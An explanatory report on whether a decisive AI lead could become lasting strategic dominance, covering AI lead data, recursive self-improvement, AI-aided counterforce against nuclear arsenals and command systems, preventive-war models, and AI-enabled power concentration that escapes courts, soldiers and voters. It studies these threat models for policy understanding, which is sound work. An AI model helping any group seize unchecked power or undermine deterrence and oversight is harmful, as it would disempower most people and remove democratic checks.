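# How a Decisive AI Advantage Could Affect Civilian Control and Democratic Institutions

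## What is a decisive AI advantage?

A decisive AI advantage is a lead in artificial intelligence so large that the state or company holding it could get its way against every rival, and keep doing so. Nobody holds such an advantage today, and specialists disagree about whether anybody could. Politicians have started talking as if somebody will gain one. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. In September 2026 the press quoted President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both as signs that a story about a race with China has taken hold in the United States. It adds that China does not yet appear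 determined to race to superintelligence.

The technology at the end of this supposed race has several names. "Artificial general intelligence" usually means AI that matches capable humans at most mental work, and "superintelligence" means something well beyond that. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the plainer term "powerful AI" for systems that outperform humans across most or all cognitive tasks.

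A decisive advantage is more than an AI lead, which is the measurable gap in AI capability between one state or company and its nearest rival, whether or not the leader can turn that gap into power. A six-month lead might mean better coding tools and higher profits. Turning it into control over other countries takes several more steps, and much of the debate is about whether those steps are possible.

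### Where the term comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's reading-group guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014) gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom was asking more about AI projects than about countries. He asked whether one project would get far enough ahead to dictate the future, and whether it would then form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

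His answer depended on how fast AI improves. In the historical cases he looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI improves gradually, a gap like that matters little, because the runner-up soon has whatever the leader has. If AI improves very fast in the final stage of development (say, because AI systems take over designing better AI systems), the leader could complete its system while a rival only slightly behind still had a far weaker one. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's guide, thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

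Grace also pointed out that AI systems could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties might control different copies. The advantage depends on how much capability one actor controls compared with what everyone else has at the time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an EA Forum reference entry, notes that technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

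Over the following decade, writers began to apply the idea to states as well as projects. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call such views the "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else.

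*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions that would have to hold for Aschenbrenner's claim to be true. The paper assumes the claim in order to examine its consequences, and does not argue for it. The first condition is that the new AI produces an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, since other states could match a gradual improvement or interfere with it. The second is that the AI undermines existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. If a rival can still credibly threaten to destroy American cities, the United States may have better drones and intelligence, and perhaps win most battles, but it does not have a decisive military advantage.

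Patell and Guest use a broader definition, taken from a forthcoming manuscript by a researcher named Coates. A state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power, economic and political as well as military, and keep that position indefinitely. The rest of this report uses the term in this sense. The military requirement is demanding, since the expected harm from a retaliatory attack has to fall below the level a leader would find unacceptably disastrous. Coates thinks that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough to give a state this advantage.

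Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, uses the term more narrowly, for any state able to knock out all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This is close to Katzke and Futerman's definition of a military advantage, and it does not specify what happens afterward.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American lead in atomic weapons is a good historical test of these definitions because it looked at least as decisive as any other lead in a single technology. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it was also the richest country in the world.

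The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 did not bring the United States the outcomes it wanted. During those four years, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the communists won the civil war in China. The Soviet Union also rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place nuclear technology under international control. The monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

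The monopoly was too short to meet Patell and Guest's definition. It is harder to say whether it also gave the United States too little power, because the country never tried to use it for conquest. Commenters on Grace's guide disagreed about this in 2014. One thought that an early attack on Soviet cities, followed by quick replenishment of the American stockpile, might have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge stretch of territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would more likely have absorbed the loss of a few cities and overrun the rest of Europe. The answer depends partly on the size of the stockpile. The essay *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* puts it above 100 by 1950, by which time atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths. The essay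 concludes that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be decisive.

The nuclear-policy writers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani interpret the episode differently. In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, they attribute American inaction to ethical, political and normative constraints.

These views are more compatible than they look, because "ability" can mean either what a state could do if it were willing to do anything or what it could do given its actual leaders and public. By the late 1940s the United States may have had a decisive advantage in the first sense. But it could have kept its nuclear monopoly only by attacking, or credibly threatening to attack, the Soviet Union, its recent ally. A few prominent people urged this, but the country wasn't willing to do it, and the monopoly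 ended after four years. Any AI lead raises the same question of whether it would last if its holder did nothing violent to protect it. Patell and Guest call a deliberate choice not to exploit such a position "restraint", meaning a policy of not threatening rivals' survival even after gaining the means to do so.

An AI lead is harder to see than the nuclear one was. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts how American and British weather aircraft detected the Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and how some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it until they saw other intelligence. A training run can't be detected this way. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so two governments could look at the same situation and disagree about who is ahead.

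### Strategic stability and two kinds of attack

By the late 1950s, mutual assured destruction had replaced the atomic monopoly. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains that if each side's weapons can survive the other's first strike, near-certain retaliation deters both. Specialists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first.

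In a June 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, in effect, that each was safer if the other could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The statement aimed to remove "incentives for a first nuclear strike" by giving priority to "highly survivable systems", weapons that an attacker could not reliably destroy. Katzke and Futerman describe it as the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date.

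A little algebra shows why survivability carries so much weight. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a state deciding whether to strike. Let V be the value of winning, π the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and C the cost of acting, which the state pays either way. (The paper writes I for this cost.) The state is indifferent when

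πV − (1 − π)D − C = 0,

so it strikes only if the prize is worth more than

V* = [C + (1 − π)D] / π.

If D is 1,000 and C is ignored, a strike with a one-in-ten chance of disarming the enemy is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 9,000. That threshold falls to 1,000 at even odds and to about 53 at 95%. A technology that made disarming strikes more reliable would therefore weaken stability long before it made them certain to succeed.

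The model treats a strike as all or nothing, which makes the attacker's prospects look better than they are. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that if just 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal survives, it can still do vast damage to the United States. A strike that destroys 95% of the warheads may therefore be a failed strike, so π is not the share of missiles destroyed. Stability also depends on how each side perceives the other's capabilities. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), warns that a perceived technological imbalance can by itself intensify the rivalry, as each side fears being left behind. That fear would arise while governments are already arming. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the United States, China and Russia upgrading their arsenals to close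 gaps they perceive in their deterrents.

Writers on AI often confuse two reasons a worried state might attack. It might attack preventively, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, for example by bombing a half-built data centre because of what its owner might do in three years. Or it might attack pre-emptively, because it believes the rival is about to strike, for example by launching missiles because the other side seems to be fuelling its own.

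Katzke and Futerman call an attack on American AI infrastructure "preemptive" because it would come before the superintelligence exists, but that is close to the textbook description of a preventive attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write of "preventive strikes" that become feasible once AI-based intelligence reveals where an opponent's missiles and submarines are. Those strikes could be preventive or preemptive, since an attacker who knows where the targets are could have either motive. *Strategic Preemption* uses "preemption" to describe a contest to build AGI first, which need not involve an attack.

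Confusing the fear of an imminent strike with the fear of a rival's future power matters in practice because the two call for different remedies. Hotlines, slower alert procedures and visible signs that no attack is coming can calm a state that fears an imminent strike. They are much less reassuring to a state that believes its rival is peaceful now but will be unstoppable in five years. That state needs some reason to trust how its rival will behave once it is far more powerful. In a crisis, the two fears could also reinforce each other. Rendall and colleagues observe that worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack even if the worries were unjustified.

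### Who controls the state that wins

A particular person or office would direct a country's AI, and the rest of the country would have to accept their decisions. The discussion so far has left this out by treating "the United States" and "China" as single actors.

Civilian control means that the armed forces are subordinate to civilian political leaders. Democratic checks are the ways legislatures, courts, elections, the press and officials can limit or remove those in power. A country can have civilian control without working democratic checks, as when the army obeys a president who ignores the courts. People in long-established democracies tend to confuse the two because they are used to having both.

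In September 1957, Arkansas's elected governor, Orval Faubus, defied a federal court's integration order by using the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school. Later that month, President Eisenhower took the Guard under federal command and sent in paratroopers to get the students into the school. The troops followed civilian orders in both cases, but only Eisenhower's orders upheld the law.

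Civilian control can also conflict with democracy. Officers who refuse an order to shut down a parliament are disobeying a civilian leader to protect a democratic check. An army that picks which orders to follow is dangerous in its own right, but rulers have always had to consider that theirs might refuse. AI could remove that possibility. An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or office rather than the law or several authorities, and a force built that way could be under flawless civilian control and still shut down a parliament when ordered to.

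Concentration of power is the broader term for a shift of control over political, military or economic outcomes to a small group that others cannot check. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define the extreme case more narrowly. AI must enable a small group to acquire power, the group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A president who packs the courts and then loses the next election has concentrated power but falls far short of this definition.

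They define power, adapting the sociologist Max Weber, as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours even when others resist. This clearly resembles Patell and Guest's account of decisive strategic advantage, since both concern whether an actor can prevail over resistance and then keep its position. They differ in whose resistance the actor must overcome, which is that of foreign governments in one case and that of most people, including fellow citizens, in the other.

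Katzke and Futerman make two causal claims about a decisive AI advantage. The first is that pursuing one makes war between states more likely, because rivals who expect to end up at the leader's mercy may attack before it gets there, even if the advantage was never attainable. The second is that AI powerful enough to dominate other countries would also free whoever controls it from the constraints that soldiers, officials, courts and voters now impose. Amadori and colleagues likewise think it unclear whether a state that won the race could remain stable internally. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, an AI lead too small to disarm a nuclear-armed rival might still be large enough to let a government manage without the cooperation of its own people, because they have no nuclear weapons to deter it.

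## Can an AI lead become decisive?

AI leads today last for months, but a decisive strategic advantage has to last indefinitely. To gain one, a leader would have to widen its lead or at least stop others from catching up, turn better software into a much bigger economy and stronger armed forces, and overcome the threat of nuclear retaliation. These steps depend on each other. For example, satellites and interceptors for missile defense take years to build, so a lead that rivals close in seven months may end before the leader can use it.

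### How big the leads are now

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

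A company that got ahead under these conditions had little time to use its lead. The American lead over China has been steadier. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In Epoch's scores up to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, among the strongest Chinese models, scored 153.2. The gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max is a little uncertain because their error ranges overlap slightly.

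A rival may not need to train its own model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which 8 points would take about seven months. The two estimates of the lag can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. An open model can match the best closed model of four months earlier and still be well short of the current one.

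These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its best system private could be further ahead than the index shows.

### Can AI research feed on itself?

The ECI figures illustrate Bostrom's point that the same lead in months matters more when progress is faster. At 14 points a year, a follower seven months behind is about 8 points behind. If progress became twice as fast for everyone and the follower stayed seven months behind, the gap would be about 16 points. Whether a lead can grow therefore depends a lot on whether AI progress will speed up, which we might expect mainly because AI now helps with AI research.

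Better AI helps researchers find training methods that produce still better AI from the same chips, and the cycle repeats. The cycle won't necessarily accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop would have to be. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. (On one simple measure, training a model as good as GPT-2, from 2019, took about 700 times less computing by 2026.) Progress accelerates by itself, with no extra researchers or chips, if

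a + bc > 1.

Here the rate of new improvements changes by a% when efficiency rises by 1% and AI capability stays fixed, and by b% when AI capability rises by 1%. Capability itself rises by c% when efficiency rises by 1%. Economists have found that a is well below 1 in older industries, from farming to semiconductors, which is why those industries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing at a steady rate. AI adds bc to a. If a + bc is still below 1, growth slows as efficiency rises, and the acceleration ends.

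Nobody has a good measurement of b, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate the other quantities and calculate how large b would have to be. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both been tripling each year, so that in the long run 1% more research effort yields about 1% more efficiency. They also estimate that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 ECI points, and assume that better algorithms help as much as extra compute does. Each additional ECI point would then have to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

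Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. In a company survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated their gain from using Claude at about fourfold, which is 9% a point when compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold.

Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the engineers overestimated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI and employs Cunningham, raises a similar doubt about an earlier Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), citing research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026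 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would come to only about 4% a point, although a company's research speed isn't quite the same as its engineers' productivity.

These averages may hide a rising trend. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes an index that Anthropic published in September 2026, which rates research work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5, but METR warns in its review that research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it.

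Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the index is a prototype Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records. It tracks the share of work that AI leads, which can rise much faster than the pace of research. One reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, is that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company. Computer scientists call this problem Amdahl's law. If people still have to do a quarter of the work at the old speed, the whole job can get at most four times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly.

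A shortage of computing power could limit AI progress more than a shortage of researchers. Researchers test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, with only 10% going to final training runs. AI can propose experiments much faster than chips can run them. AI may also help with some parts of the work much more than others. If training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up for a while and is then held back by whatever AI can't yet improve.

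More importantly for military power, AI might accelerate at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, and improve much more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Whoever leads in AI might then gain a great deal in hacking but very little in shipbuilding.

None of this rules out a general acceleration. Two of the paper's authors wrote for METR (2026) that the evidence for these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that a rapid, extended acceleration remains possible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the company finds the help valuable. Forecasts vary a lot. In August 2025 a group of experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which counts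 both chips and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. The evidence so far suggests that the feedback loop is real and strengthening but still too weak to accelerate by itself.

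Even a strong loop would help the leader less if followers could copy its methods. How much followers gained from copying might depend on how many chips they had. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that recent algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. In the extreme case, a country that stole the leader's methods but had far fewer chips would gain little from them. The leader would face a similar limit, because it would need bigger data centres to benefit from its own better algorithms. Local opposition in the United States already ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

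### From better AI to a bigger economy

Suppose a state with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, uses AI to grow faster than everyone else. It starts with one-third as much output as the rest of the world combined, so it reaches half of the world total once that ratio has tripled:

((1 + g) / (1 + r))^t = 3,

where g is the state's annual growth rate, r is the growth rate elsewhere and t is the number of years. With 3% growth elsewhere, a state growing at 10% a year gets there in about 17 years. At 30% a year it takes about five.

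China grew at close to 10% a year for three decades, but it started poor and could adopt technology that already existed. No large economy has come near 30%. Current evidence on AI doesn't suggest growth near either rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. The executives could be wrong about a technology that is changing this fast, but their forecast would have to be far too low to be consistent with growth of 10% a year.

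The example also assumes that only the leader's growth speeds up. If the rest of the world starts growing at 30% too, after a delay of seven months, which is China's average lag in AI models, the leader's share of world output rises from 25% to about 28% during the delay and then stops rising. To reach half, the leader would have to be the only one growing at that rate for nearly five years.

*Engines of Power* (2023), by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, argues that general-purpose technologies, those like electricity that find uses across the whole economy, change military power broadly and slowly, partly by raising productivity. It also argues that a strong industrial base in such a technology helps a country much more than being the first to invent it. Ding's later book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), makes a similar point about the late nineteenth century, when Germany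 led in the chemical industry but the United States pulled ahead because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers and spread machine-based manufacturing throughout its economy.

If Ding and Dafoe are right, the number of months between two countries' best models is a poor guide to which country will end up stronger. A country with weaker models could still do better at getting its hospitals, factories and army to use AI.

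AI could spread through the economy faster than electricity did. Factory owners took decades to reorganise around electric motors, whereas a new AI model can reach customers on the day its developer releases it, and a capable enough model could do much of the reorganising. But fast diffusion also helps followers, unless the leader keeps its best AI at home. A government that stopped its AI companies from selling abroad would reduce the revenue they use to buy the next round of chips, which would weaken one of the feedback loops that might extend its lead.

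A leader that did end up with half the world's output could outspend any rival on almost everything, and its government might depend less on its own taxpayers. It still might not be able to make a nuclear-armed rival obey. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and that American conventional forces are far stronger, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues Russia cares enough about. He draws on theorists such as Thomas Schelling, who thought that contests between nuclear powers depend more on which side will risk more than on which is stronger.

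### Finding the weapons

Lalwani lists three ways to take away a rival's second-strike capability. An attacker can destroy all of the rival's weapons in one blow, stop the order to launch from getting through, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. The attacker would probably try some combination of these.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that such an attack was getting easier before the current AI boom. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they wrote that more accurate missiles and better sensors were eroding the two main protections for nuclear arsenals, hardened shelters and concealment. ("Counterforce" means aiming at an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.) Accuracy also makes an attack less horrifying. Pimpale, who cites their work, suggests that an attacker with very accurate missiles could use low-yield warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

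Pimpale's own argument is mainly about cost. He thinks a disarming strike is out of reach today because the satellites, drones, missiles and interceptors would cost too much, but that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. He looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up between half and 70% of spending. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold saving would have to come from production, including parts and materials, where Pimpale also expects savings. A star tracker, the instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

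Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Pimpale proposes finding them with satellites and then following each one with underwater drones. Radar satellites can detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface in certain conditions, and laser satellites can detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Pimpale concedes that drones still struggle to operate autonomously, but he expects AI to fix much of this.

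Winter-Levy is more doubtful about the drones. Most have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, and covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. The other side could also jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and protect its own submarines near home, where Russian and Chinese submarines generally operate anyway. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

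The Cold War offers some support to both of them. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, so a window of vulnerability can last for years. But the Navy never got good enough at tracking the submarines to carry out a disarming strike.

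Mobile launchers look like an easier problem for AI. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. American satellites and aircraft collect more data than human analysts can get through, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them. The software would only have to shrink the area that an attacker has to bombard, not find each truck exactly. Crews have traditionally moved at night or under cloud, but radar satellites can produce images in both conditions.

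Satellites can't see through everything, and many countermeasures are cheap. Launcher crews can cover roads with netting, drive faster, park in tunnels and build dummy launchers. In a crisis, their government could shoot down some of the satellites and move the launchers while the attacker could see less.

AI can also help the side that is hiding. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could do as much for deception as for detection. A defender might use it to work out which features the attacker's software looks for, then build decoys that have those features or disguise real launchers to remove them. Adding sensors could then leave the attacker with more false targets.

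A short calculation shows how hard it is to leave no survivors at all. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and each has a 1% chance of surviving a first strike, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If the attacker becomes ten times better, so that each launcher has only a 0.1% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is still about 10%. The defender can raise that to 45% by expanding its force to 600 launchers. A single surviving launcher could ruin the attacker's plans, especially if it is a submarine, which can carry as many as 200 warheads.

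The tenfold improvement still greatly lowers the minimum prize that would justify attacking 100 launchers. Under the formula from *Strategic Preemption*, that prize falls from about 1,700 to about 105, again with damage from retaliation set at 1,000 and the cost of acting ignored.

### Stopping the missiles or the order to launch

Missile defence has a poor record against large attacks, so an attacker that missed a few of its rival's weapons could not count on shooting down the missiles the rival fired back. Lalwani describes the task as tracking and hitting potentially hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, all in under 30 minutes. Winter-Levy mentions talk in the United States of spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help to tell real warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn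 from data about decoys, which rivals could spoil by staging misleading missile tests.

Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defense. He imagines tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit, an idea the United States studied in the 1980s and dropped because of the cost. His test is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of one more weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. AI would reverse that if it cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, but that is a hundredfold fall. The tenfold saving Pimpale predicts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

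His numbers are illustrative, and an attacker that had already destroyed most of the missiles would need fewer interceptors. But decoys are much cheaper than missiles. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could also deliver a bomb in other ways, such as with Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, or by having agents smuggle one in beforehand.

Disabling the command system is potentially the most dangerous approach, because it would invalidate the calculation about the 100 launchers, which assumed that each one survived or failed independently. If every launcher waits for an order over the same network, they can all fail together. Suppose the launchers are safe but the network has only a 1% chance of surviving. On average, one launcher in 100 can still fire, as before, but the attacker now escapes retaliation 99% of the time, compared with 37% when the launchers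 were independent. Building 500 more launchers wouldn't help, because they would be waiting for the same order. A single new sensor that could find every submarine of a certain type would create the same problem.

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and also the hardest to assess. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and several kinds of radio link, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. An attacker would probably need access to the network for a long time before the attack, and the defender might notice. Pimpale doesn't expect anyone to hack such systems outright either. He thinks an attacker could use flaws discovered by AI to delay or confuse a country that plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. That country would have little time to decide,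 since a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory can travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that nuclear weapons aren't on a network and can run on technology from the 1950s. They see a greater weakness in the American rule that, as far as the public knows, only the president can order a launch. Assassinating the president could paralyse the system for a time, but a government that feared this could let other people give the order.

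Some countries have arranged for nuclear retaliation without a working government. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leadership was dead. These arrangements mean that surviving weapons no longer depend on orders from the government, but they also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

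No attacker could test its plan properly. It couldn't practise on a rival's real command network, because the rival might think a war was starting, and it couldn't rehearse sinking every submarine at once. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. If the president thought there was a one-in-ten chance that decoys had fooled the whole system, they could put the chance of success at no more than 90%, however high the estimates for each launcher were.

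All of these defences take time, so the length of the lead matters. A lagging country can build more silos and submarines, but Pimpale argues that each one could cost it more than the leader pays to defeat it. That holds only while the leader has much better AI. A follower seven months behind would soon be designing cheap missiles of its own, while the leader was still launching satellites. A disarming strike would probably become realistic only if the leader had a far longer lead than the United States has had since 2023, or if AI progressed so fast that a few months' lead was enough. Lalwani accepts that very fast progress could change her conclusions about deterrence.

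A lead that fell short of this could still change the world a great deal. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear threats are credible only when a country's vital interests are at stake. American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and they probably wouldn't stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A state with far better AI might therefore win proxy wars repeatedly while leaving a rival's nuclear arsenal intact. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the race and deterrence held, it would lose the power to police the world but could still defend its own territory. China could presumably do the same if it lost, so in either case the winner would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

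## Would rivals strike first?

A rival government would have to decide whether to attack long before anyone knew if an AI lead could become decisive, because if it waited to find out, it might be too late to act. The political scientist Karl Mueller argues that the actual pace of AI progress matters less for stability than what leaders believe about it (in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

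Mueller adds that a race leads to war only if leaders acquire a reason to attack and then decide that attacking is worth the risk. The theory of preventive war explains how a government could acquire such a reason even if its rival meant no harm.

### A promise nobody can enforce

War wastes lives and money, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a deal that gives each side what it would expect to get by fighting. In "Rationalist explanations for war" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason such governments still fight is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

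A state that is about to become much stronger would gladly promise to be generous later in order to avoid a war now. Once it is stronger, it will have little reason to keep the promise, and no court can enforce it. Its rival, foreseeing this, may prefer to fight while it still has a decent chance of winning. Robert Powell developed this argument in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), which shows that a large, fast shift in power can cause a war even when each side knows everything about the other.

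AI could make such promises especially hard to believe. Patell and Guest point out that the gains from a decisive advantage might be so large that an aggressive government would accept almost any ordinary sacrifice to look harmless until it had one. Leaders who sincerely mean to behave well may also lose office, or change their minds once dominance is within reach.

A simple version of the model shows how strong the temptation to strike first can be. Two states divide something worth 1 a year, such as disputed territory and the trade that goes with it. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, but the war permanently destroys a share c of its value. The declining state would win a war with probability p this year and q next year, and it values next year's income at d times this year's.

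An income of 1 every year is worth 1/(1 − d) in total, so fighting now is worth p(1 − c)/(1 − d) to the declining state. The most its rival can offer for peace is everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year the rival will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then. The declining state therefore attacks if

p(1 − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + dq(1 − c)/(1 − d),

which simplifies to

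(1 − c)(p − dq) > 1 − d.

Suppose d is 0.9 and the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 50% to 5%. The declining state is then better off attacking as long as the war destroys less than about 78% of what the two states are fighting over.

The speed of the fall matters as much as its size. If the same drop from 50% to 5% took ten years, at 4.5 percentage points a year, the declining state would never attack in this model, even if war cost nothing. Each year the stronger side could concede enough to make up for that year's loss. A sudden jump in AI capability is more dangerous because no concession the stronger side could make that year would be big enough to make up for the declining state's loss.

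Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter for the collection that faster progress could make the world safer. She thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other, and that a quick and transparent race would give them a shared idea of what to expect. Her argument and the model can both be right, because a slow shift gives a rival less reason to attack in any given year but leaves more years in which someone could make a mistake.

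The declining state can have reason to attack even if it isn't sure that the shift is coming. Suppose it thinks its chance of winning a war will either fall to 5% or stay at 50%. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, attacking is the better choice once the probability of that fall is above about 19%. The threshold rises to 37% if war would destroy half the prize, and to 70% if it would destroy 70%.

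These thresholds lend some support to Katzke and Futerman's argument that the same assumptions that might persuade the United States to race for superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. If the American government is confident enough of gaining a decisive advantage to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, it can't easily assume that Beijing puts the chance below 19%.

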